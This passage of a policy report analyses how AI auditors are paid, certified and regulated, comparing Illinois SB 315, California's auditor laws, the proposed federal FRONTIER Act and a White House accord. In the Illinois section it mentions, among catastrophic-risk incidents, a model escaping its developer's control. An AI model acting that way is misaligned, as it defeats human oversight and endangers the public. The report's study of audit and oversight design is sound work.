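The mildest reform lets the company keep choosing its auditor but forbids fees that depend on the result. Credit rating agencies agreed to a similar rule with New York's attorney general in 2008, under which issuers would pay for ratings upfront. The client can then no longer withhold the fee after a bad report, but it can still hire a different auditor the next year, so most of *V* remains.

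With pooled fees, every developer above a certain size would pay into a fund, and the fund would pay the auditors. The fee would be hard to set. Gujarat could use a flat rate because one factory audit costs much the same as another. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier developers vary far more in cost, and a flat fee would underfund the hardest ones. The fund would need several fee bands, and companies would argue about which one they belonged in. A pool also achieves little if the company still chooses the auditor, because auditors could still win work by being lenient.

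A regulator could choose the auditor instead, ideally by lot from a list of qualified firms. This directly addresses the problem of companies shopping for a lenient auditor, but it needs enough auditors who can do the job about equally well. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms at work in its first year, whereas only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and some would have to withdraw because of their ties to the developer. Developers would also object to giving their secrets to a firm they had not picked. A government could abuse the power to choose by sending a hostile auditor to a company it disliked or a friendly one to a company it favoured. A random draw, with a right to object on stated grounds, would answer most of these complaints. New York could try it now, because plenty of firms can calculate an impact ratio.

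Insurers could also pay for audits. As with AIUC-1, they would have a reason to want faults found, but their losses are capped at the policy limit. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Society gains $5 million a year on average. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million gains only $25,000, so it would not buy the audit. Insurers also compete for customers, so a company could choose one with undemanding auditors.

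Charities already fund some evaluators, so those evaluators don't need fees from developers, but they still need a developer's permission for inside access. Bak-Coleman's criticism of the AI Evaluator Forum was partly about who these donors are.

No single way of paying auditors seems right for every case. Random assignment and a fixed fee suit routine audits that many firms can do. Insurers are useful where losses are frequent, modest and likely to lead to a claim. For the few developers whose mistakes could be catastrophic, a levy controlled by a public body is probably the least bad choice, although the shortage of auditors would limit it at first.

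### Certifying people, processes or firms

An independent auditor may still be incompetent. On September 29, 2026, the White House released an accord in which leading AI companies accepted assessments by outside auditors or evaluators. It does not say who is qualified to carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of assessors' work. (Desai runs Schellman, an accredited firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from tighter rules on who may compete with it.)

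In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to vouch for the quality of AI assurance. A scheme could certify or register individual auditors, certify the processes they use, or accredit the firms they work for. The government excluded the certification of AI products from this work.

Certification could apply to an auditing process, such as a particular method of bias audit. Customers would then know what they were buying, and two firms using the method should get similar results. But best practice is still changing, and a certificate could suggest a consensus that does not exist. It could also discourage a firm from improving its method. Certification is complicated because auditors often combine several processes for one client, and it can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products, certification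 took six months to a year on average, and the cost deterred many firms.

It is hard to accredit assurance firms because some test models, some review paperwork and some sell software, and one set of requirements would not fit them all. Accreditors also have few standards to apply. The government expects both approaches to become more useful as the market matures.

The government therefore began with individuals. The UK Cyber Security Council already set professional standards for people working in cyber security, which gave it an example to follow, and BCS, the professional body for IT, had called for a register of AI assurance professionals. Even so, the government thought it might be too early for a regulated profession like law or dentistry. It planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics and an agreed list of skills, and to certify auditors first because auditing is a relatively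 mature part of the field. Research with the Alan Turing Institute had found no clear route into the job. Firms mostly trained auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use.

The consortium meant to build the profession launched in June 2026, chaired by BCS. According to techUK, which leads its industry advisory group, the consortium has a year to write the code and the skills framework and to map the information auditors need from their clients. A certification scheme would come later. Separately, the government has set aside £11 million for new assurance methods.

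The roadmap proposes no change to who chooses or pays the auditor. Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees and current certificates, yet they still reported many readings falsely under the old rules. A certificate of competence can show that an auditor is able to find a problem, but it gives the auditor no new reason to report one.

### What people in the trade think of certification

*Going pro?* comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who audit or evaluate AI, write standards or train auditors. Most agreed that the work requires technical skill, legal knowledge and experience of managing risk. They doubted that one person could be expert in all three and preferred teams. Teams are a sensible solution, but one member's certificate is weak evidence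 that the team has all three kinds of expertise, and a small firm may be unable to afford so many specialists.

The interviewees agreed less than they seemed to. Some, especially those from finance, wanted to reserve the word "audit" for a formal examination with defined consequences, while others used it as a convenient label for whatever they sold. The skills an auditor needs also depend on the type of AI system. One interviewee said the practices for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models, so someone certified to audit chatbots might be a beginner with agents. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms, which would help if customers check which track an auditor has passed.

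Almost everyone wanted common standards, and several people thought their own organisation should write them. They were less impressed with the existing standards. One auditor said a company could meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". Some thought even a weak standard would help by getting companies used to being assessed. Others thought a poor standard would turn assurance into a formality and damage the profession's reputation. New York's experience gives some support to this concern, since employers could satisfy its law with an audit based on random numbers.

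Nearly all the interviewees favoured some kind of certification or accreditation for auditors, but they disagreed about who should provide it. BABL AI and ForHumanity already train and certify auditors under their own programmes. Groves and colleagues conclude that certifying auditors is "not a silver bullet".

### The new laws in California and Virginia

Three American laws passed in 2026 deal with the quality of AI auditors. Two of them use the term "independent verification organisation" (IVO) for an outside body that would assess AI systems with a state's approval.

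| Law | What it does | Main date | Is anyone obliged to take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of whether to create a framework for IVOs | Report due November 1, 2026 | No |
| California SB 813 | Tells a state agency to set criteria for designating auditors as IVOs | January 1, 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a public register of AI auditors | January 1, 2029 | Yes, anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit |

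Virginia's bill would originally have created a state licence for IVOs and a board to advise on it, according to VPAP's *Virginia Information Technologies Agency; artificial intelligence; independent verification organizations* (2026). The version that passed only orders a study. Fathom (2026), a group that promotes IVOs, reports the votes as 84 to 14 and 40 to 0. The Transparency Coalition describes the law as an instruction to recommend licensing legislation. But under the text in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), a legislative commission must evaluate whether a framework is feasible, and consider licences only if it recommends a framework. The commission must also examine what the scheme would cost and whether anyone can measure the risks.

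SB 813, which the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) traces to Fathom, also became milder. An earlier draft would have set up a state commission to write two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and a higher one for safety, according to the California Assembly. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Its criteria must cover whether an IVO can assess risks, employs people with enough technical expertise and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge these companies a market-rate fee, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also have procedures for suspending an IVO for conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and lapses in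 cybersecurity.

The framework is voluntary, as the office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, says. No developer has to hire an IVO, and an auditor who dislikes the criteria can work without the IVO title.

AB 1405 has more force. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. This is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars registered auditors from assessing their own work or having interests that would impair their independence. Nobody can work on an audit if they had a significant role in its subject matter at the company during the previous 12 months. Auditors also cannot negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. This rule would have applied to the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic if that assessment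 had been a covered audit. The legislature dropped a ban in an earlier version that would have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit.

The auditor's report must state its limitations, including anything in its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access. This improves on the audits described so far, many of which left readers to guess. However, the auditor only has to give the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

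Registration does not test an auditor's competence. Auditors send the agency a description of up to 500 words, a list of their certificates and an account of their procedures, which they can partly redact. The agency publishes these and states that it endorses nobody. Both California laws wisely require such a disclaimer. *Going pro?* mentions a British survey in which 53% of people wrongly believed that AI tools need a certificate before they go on sale. The agency may investigate reports of misconduct, but the law does not require it to inspect audits routinely. New York also relied on complaints and received very few. California could receive even fewer, because hardly anyone outside the audited company will see the audits. Complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own staff, whom AB 1405 protects from retaliation.

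According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft as premature, arguing that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of uneven quality and create distrust. The final law only partly answers this objection. It requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and for much of AI none are available. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under a previous version of the bill.

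### A public auditor of auditors

None of these laws creates a body that regularly checks whether auditors did their work properly. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) proposed an oversight board for AI auditors, modelled partly on the PCAOB. Such a board would receive every audit report, check the evidence behind a random sample and repeat some of the tests. It could publish its findings and bar careless or dishonest auditors.

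The board would need to repeat only some of the audits. If a firm falsifies three of its ten audits in a year and the board rechecks each audit with a probability of 20%, the chance that it picks at least one of the three is 49% (1 − 0.8³). At 5%, the chance is only 14%. If each audit costs $300,000, repeating one in five would add an average of $60,000 per audit, which frontier developers could easily afford. Rechecking a sample of tests inside each audit, as Gujarat did with its readings, would cost even less.

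Staff would be harder to find than money, because the board would compete with developers and auditors for the same people. The board would also be one more place where developers' secrets have to be kept safe.

Auditors can also corrupt an overseer. Between 2015 and 2017, partners at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with the help of current and former board staff. They used the lists to improve the paperwork for those audits before the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly for this and partly because its staff had cheated in training exams. An AI oversight board would need strict rules on staff leaving to work for auditors, and should keep its choice of audits secret for as long as possible. Even with these precautions, it would need outside oversight.

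### Licences, large firms and uninvited investigators

Stricter rules for auditors tend to favour large firms, which can spread the costs of registration, records and quality control over many clients. Licensed accountants have another advantage in California, where AB 1405 treats them as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards. Their own board also investigates complaints against them. The largest accounting firms already dominate audits under the Digital Services Act, although FTI, the consultancy that criticised X while X was under investigation, is not one of them.

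American accountancy's experience suggests that losing small audit firms is not always bad. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox's *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Those that left had been worse on average than those that stayed, and their former clients seem to have received stricter audits afterwards. But accountancy had agreed standards for judging quality. In AI auditing, small specialists often invent the methods, and a rule that drove them out could leave the field to firms that are better at paperwork than at testing models.

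Researchers and journalists who investigate AI systems without permission have no client to please. Much of what the public knows about New York's hiring law comes from them, including the Cornell students who searched for audits. They can also change how companies behave. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for identifying sex from photographs. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, still had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group.

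These investigators usually have black-box access at best, and they may break a website's terms of use to get it, for example by creating false accounts. In 2020 a federal court in Washington found that researchers who planned to test hiring websites for discrimination in this way would not commit a computer crime. A company can still shut investigators out, as Facebook did in 2021 to researchers at New York University who were studying political advertising on its platform.

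AB 1405 probably does not cover most of this outside testing. It defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, and a covered audit as one that concerns internal controls, processes or systems. A reporter who tests a chatbot for a story seems to be outside both definitions. The case is harder for a university laboratory that a civil rights group pays to find out whether a hiring tool breaks state law, because the laboratory works for someone else and its tests bear directly on compliance. The law is written for audits with a cooperative client, who receives a report and an explanation of how to fix each problem. The agency can write regulations, and before 2029 it could use them to clarify that outside testing without the company's consent needs no registration.

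## American laws and pledges that require outside audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, will require the largest frontier AI developers to pay for an outside audit every year from 2028. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026. California's and Virginia's new laws on auditors do not require any AI developer to hire one. Later in July, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would require audits nationwide and stop states from enforcing their own versions. In September, six AI companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors voluntarily.

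### From disclosure to audits

Illinois built on a Californian law of 2025, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain the reasoning. AI companies have much of the technical expertise, so SB 53 trusts them to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later policies. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

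New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), such laws commonly require risk assessments, incident reports, and reports on each model. The company writes all of these documents. Outsiders can read and criticise them, but they can't easily tell whether the company did what it described. A developer could say it tests every model for help with biological weapons but skip the test for a model that only its own staff use, and nobody outside would notice. Illinois is the third state to impose duties of this kind on large developers, and the first to add a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

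### How the requirements compare

The FRONTIER Act would require every "large" developer to have a yearly compliance audit, and every "very large" one to also have regular assessments by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed assessment | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits start January 1, 2028 | Bill introduced July 23, 2026, and sent to two House committees | Same bill | Voluntary; signed September 29, 2026 |
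| Who it covers | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | The same, but above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the law's rules on safety plans and reports | Whether the developer follows its own safety plan | Whether the plan, management, monitoring and safeguards are adequate | The safety of the company's models |
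| Criteria | The law and the company's plan | The company's plan, which must meet federal minimum requirements | Whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | Not in the commitments |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months | Hire by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing |
| Who may do it | A competent outsider with no financial interest in the developer | The same | An IVO with a federal licence | Not defined |
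| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | Materials, records, staff and systems | The same, with tighter limits on secrecy rules | Not in the commitments |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | The same | The same | Not in the commitments |
| After a bad finding | The state can sue for up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per further violation | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | The developer must respond; the government can restrict a model if the danger is imminent | No penalty |

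SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but engineers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it. A model trained more efficiently could therefore be just as dangerous and still fall outside both laws. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover such models.

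The two laws also cover different companies. For example, the FRONTIER Act, but not SB 315, would require a compliance audit of a start-up that had trained a frontier model, spent $2 billion on AI and earned $100 million over three years.

### What auditors will check in Illinois

SB 315 requires each large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law counts only certain kinds of incident, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The framework must explain what safeguards the developer uses, how it protects its models' weights, and how it decides whether a model is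 dangerous, for which it sets its own thresholds.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards once a model can complete 80% of the steps in a test of virus-making skills. Its newest model completes 70%, so the developer releases it without the extra safeguards. The auditor reads the test records, confirms the figure and reports that the developer complied. Biologists might think that 40% was already too dangerous, but the law does not require the auditor to give an opinion on that. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a company can pass an audit by meeting an objective that was too easy.

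A strict framework also carries more legal risk than a lenient one, because a developer that breaks its own rules breaks the law. This gives lawyers a reason to make the framework vague. Publishing the frameworks partly counters this, since researchers can compare them and criticise the weakest.

The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The law calls for auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards but doesn't set a level of assurance. One auditor could therefore rely on documents while another repeated the developer's tests, and their conclusions could look the same. To tell which approach was used, readers will have to look at the description of methods that the report must include.

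Auditors and developers could also dispute access. SB 315 entitles the auditor to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. It doesn't mention staff or systems, so an auditor who wanted to interview an engineer or test a model might have to argue about what "materials" means. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by explicitly covering both. Under either law, the developer could make a compliance auditor work on its premises and forbid note-taking. A ban on notes would protect secrets, but it would also make the auditor's work much harder to check later.

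The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe each redaction and the reason for it as far as secrecy allows. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version. SB 315 does not require the auditor to check the redactions, a step METR took for Anthropic, so the public and the state could not easily spot a redaction that hid an embarrassing finding.

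Only the attorney general can sue. The penalty for a first violation, such as having no audit, is at most $1 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs at least that much, so a developer could save money by skipping its first one. It would risk bad publicity and a penalty of up to $3 million for the next violation, which should deter most companies. But the penalties are probably too small to change a decision about releasing a profitable model.

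### Where the FRONTIER Act came from

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, first wrote a much broader proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Their June 2 draft also covered jobs, cybersecurity, research and free speech. A licensed IVO would have both audited a developer's compliance and assessed whether its safeguards were adequate.

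The FRONTIER Act separates these tasks and lets an unlicensed firm do the compliance audit. This should make it easier to find auditors, but an auditor who checks only compliance may never report that a plan is inadequate. The bill also counts a catastrophe only if it arises from a single incident, which the June draft did not require. It omits the draft's section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, although employees may be the only people who know that a company has hidden something from its auditor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

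### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The licensed assessment deals with the main weakness of the Illinois audit, because an IVO would judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Its standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. One simple way to read the standard is

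*B* > *p* × *H*

where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* is the chance of a catastrophe and *H* is the harm it would cause. Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. It passes if the yearly chance of that disaster is below 5%. An assessor who puts the chance at 1% would approve the safeguards, while one who puts it at 10% would not.

Nobody can yet measure such a chance with much confidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes advantages of outside assessment, including fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise. But it also identifies problems: evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, future uses and misuses are hard to predict, and people disagree about which risks matter most. All of these problems affect *p* or *H*, so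 two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The standard is also lenient because it doesn't require every safeguard that costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. In the example above, with a 1% chance of disaster, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. Even if a $20 million safeguard would halve that harm, the developer would pass without it, because the $50 billion benefit already exceeds $10 billion. The bill also doesn't explain how to value lives or whose benefits count, although the people who profit from a model may not be the ones it endangers. Federal regulations would have to settle much of this, and the bill gives officials only 180 days to write them.

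### After an IVO finds a problem

An IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes to the final text before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the IVO's recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to tell the government whether those steps were adequate.

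The bill penalises a developer that fails to respond to recommendations, but it does not expressly require the developer to carry them out. It leaves regulators to decide when corrective action is mandatory. Without a strong rule from them, a developer could respond on time, reject the recommendations and pay no penalty.

The bill deals better with configuration drift. If an IVO concludes that new information or a change to a model has invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it must report this within seven days. The government could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

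If an IVO concludes that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, then issue renewable orders of up to 90 days each. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The secretary's power under the bill depends largely on the word "imminent", which the bill defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A narrow reading covers only disasters that are about to happen, which could leave the secretary powerless until it was nearly too late. Read literally, the definition could cover any serious risk that exists today, even if the disaster might be years away. That would give the secretary, a politician, great power over individual companies.

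### Licences and legal immunity for assessors

To get a licence, an IVO would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. Few existing evaluators would easily meet the first condition. Bak-Coleman criticised the AI Evaluator Forum for its members' ties to the industry, and a strict regulator might license hardly anyone. The duty to hire an IVO would begin only after the government had licensed one with room for a client, and developers would then have up to a year to comply. The assessments would therefore never start if no organisation qualified, and if only one did, every very large developer would have to compete for its time.

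The developer would choose and pay its IVO, so it could shop around for a lenient one. The bill bans fees that depend on the result of a compliance audit, but leaves conflicts of interest in licensed assessments to regulation. The strongest threat to a careless IVO is losing its licence. The government would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified lacked acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives IVOs a good reason to document the problems they find.

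Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs to be careful. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless someone could prove that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Even a grossly careless IVO would therefore be protected. There is a case for some immunity, since few small firms could insure against a billion-dollar disaster, but a cap on damages would have kept some of the pressure without driving those firms away.

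### One national rule or several state ones

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from requiring AI developers to make disclosures, undergo outside audits or report incidents related to catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. New York City's rules on hiring tools would remain in force, because states and cities could still regulate how employers and other customers use AI.

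Supporters want a single national standard. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, argues in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that it covers only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone. Fathom, which promotes IVOs and takes no money from companies, also welcomed the bill. The supporters' case is fairly strong on efficiency. There are already too few auditors, and if a dozen states required separate audits of the same company, they would spend much of their time repeating work.

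The federal FRONTIER Act is stronger than most of Illinois's SB 315, despite the objection that it would replace stronger state rules with a weaker federal one. Illinois can demand at most $1 million for a first violation, however long it lasts, whereas 30 days of the same violation could cost $30 million under the federal bill. SB 315 requires developers to report the theft of model weights only if somebody dies or is injured, while the federal bill would require them to report any such theft. The federal bill would also let state attorneys general sue under it.

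Illinois is stricter about honesty, though. SB 315 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in any setting, unless they spoke reasonably and in good faith. The federal bill penalises false statements only in certain documents that developers publish or file, such as reports on new models, registration statements and replies to an IVO's assessment. In the reports on new models, a false statement is penalised only if the developer knew it was false. A chief executive who misled the public in an interview could break the Illinois law but not the federal one.

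The bill's ban on state rules would also apparently take effect at once, since the bill gives no later start date for it, while the first federal audits could be a year away. Suppose the bill became law on January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois audits are due to begin. Illinois could no longer enforce its audit requirement, but developers would have until January 2029 to hire a federal compliance auditor. Congress could easily close this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal audits began.

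A national rule that barred further state laws would also keep states from experimenting, which would make it harder to find out whether a different kind of audit worked better. Illinois wrote its audit requirement after California had tried disclosure, and Congress borrowed much of Illinois's wording. Illinois's more flexible approach lets a developer follow a federal rule instead if the state finds it at least substantially equivalent.

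### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic circulated its own confidential draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's approach differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in the order of events. The act would let the secretary of commerce stop a model first and justify the decision afterwards. The developer could demand a hearing within the department, but until there was a final order, courts could review a temporary one only on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's approach would better protect companies against a government that wanted to punish a critic or help a rival, but it would also delay action when hours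 might matter. A law could meet both concerns by allowing a very short emergency order and requiring a judge's approval to extend it.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A company that helps write the rules for its own auditors has a conflict of interest, although it may know better than most lawmakers what an auditor needs to see.

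### The White House accord

President Trump and the six companies signed their accord on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company committed to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, set up technical safety controls, and have an independent committee of its board review compliance. None of these four commitments had a date.

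The accord's deadlines came on December 3, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December 31, each company is to have its internal team and external auditor in place and to announce a timetable for the technical controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold the board committee's meeting by the same date. The accord still carries no penalties for missing a deadline, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

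Each company is to hire its auditor at least a month before its own standards are due, which is awkward because an auditor needs criteria to audit against. The companies are also to write those criteria themselves, so a critic could fairly call this self-policing. An auditor hired early could point out standards that are too vague to check, but one who helped write them should not then audit the company against them.

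A company can also keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor. The commitments set no deadline for finishing the audit, and they don't specify which models it will cover, how much access the auditor will get or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. Desai pointed out that the accord also doesn't define the auditor's qualifications or independence. A three-week review of one chatbot would count as much as a year-long examination of the whole company.

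No definition in the accord settles whether a firm such as Goodfire is independent enough to be the external auditor. OpenAI named Goodfire as an assessor in November, although Anthropic had invested in it. Six companies are hiring from a very small field in the same few weeks, so some may well choose auditors with ties to the industry or little experience of this work.

The accord would not exempt a developer from the Illinois audit, because it is voluntary. SB 315 lets the state accept a federal rule in place of its own only if that rule requires audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

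The accord's main advantage is that its auditors should start work about a year before those in Illinois, which gives them time to learn how to examine a frontier developer before a law depends on the result. The six companies could make that year much more useful by publishing their auditors' names, contracts and findings, with limited redactions like those METR negotiated with Anthropic.

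## Whether passing an audit counts as obeying the law

Passing an audit rarely settles whether a company has obeyed the law. The auditor gives an opinion, but a court or regulator usually still reaches its own. Lawmakers can change this by giving an audit or certificate one of four main legal effects.

| Legal effect | What happens if somebody sues a company that passed |
|---|---|
| None | The case goes ahead as if the company had no certificate |
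| Evidence of reasonable care | The court may count the audit in the company's favour, along with everything else it hears |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes the company took reasonable care unless the other side produces evidence that it did not |
| Full defence | The claim fails, even if the company was careless |

### Colorado, Connecticut and California

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, complying with the state's new AI rules is no defence to breaking any other law. The governor signed the bill in May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI Act, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It requires companies that use AI in important decisions, such as whom to hire, to tell the people affected, explain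 unfavourable decisions and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. A rejected applicant could therefore still sue an employer for discrimination even if an auditor had confirmed that the employer sent every notice. The act also voids contract terms that would make the software's developer pay for the employer's own discrimination.

According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), the replacement also dropped the old duty to take reasonable care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) still expects businesses to use AI governance standards to show reasonable care. They could do that in an ordinary negligence case, but American courts have long treated following common practice as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboats without working radios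 missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. The court held their owners liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

Connecticut has written the evidence approach into its discrimination law. Since October 1, 2026, employers there cannot defend against a discrimination complaint by pointing to their use of an automated tool. But a court or the state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing, including its "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope", according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*. ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* notes that this is not a formal safe harbour, which would protect any company that met set conditions. The approach suits bias audits because a court can give little weight to an old audit of a different version of the tool.

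California considered much stronger protection. The March 2025 draft of SB 813 would have let private bodies designated by the state's attorney general certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a certificate would have been a full defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defence would have covered the developer, businesses that used the product and individual users.

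After criticism, the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the resulting May draft. An injured person could have overcome this presumption with evidence that the court found contrary to it, which does not sound like a high hurdle. By the time SB 813 became law in 2026, it mainly told a state agency to set criteria for auditors. (The EU's harmonised standards also create a rebuttable presumption, but only about the requirements they cover.)

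### What the Texas law protects

Texas has a full defence in force, but it is narrower than some summaries suggest. The defence refers to guidance from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a framework for managing AI risks and a version of it for generative AI. DLA Piper (2025) lists substantial compliance with the generative AI version, or with another recognised framework, as a safe harbour by itself.

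Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback from someone who believes there is a violation, testing, following a state agency's guidelines, or an internal review. Compliance with a framework such as NIST's matters only for the internal review, which counts if the company also substantially complies with the framework. A company that followed NIST's guidance perfectly but never noticed the violation would not qualify.

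Oddly, a clean audit does not trigger the defence, because it finds no violation, but an audit that does find one probably triggers it, since the audit would count as testing or feedback even if the company follows no framework. The clause also doesn't expressly require the company to fix the violation. Read literally, it would protect a company that learned its system was breaking the law and kept selling it. A court might well reject that reading, but the legislature could have ruled it out in a few words.

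The defence applies only to lawsuits the state's attorney general brings under this act, which bans discrimination by AI only when it is intentional. The defence would not help an employer against a federal claim. The act also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, so a certificate adds nothing to that presumption.

### Why a clean bias audit does not defeat a discrimination claim

American employment law forbids "disparate treatment", or treating people worse because of a trait such as race or sex. It also restricts "disparate impact", where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a group and the employer cannot justify it by the needs of the job. A bias audit measures group averages, so it cannot show why an employer rejected a particular woman. It is more relevant to disparate impact, but only if it covered the same practice, group and employer that the lawsuit concerns.

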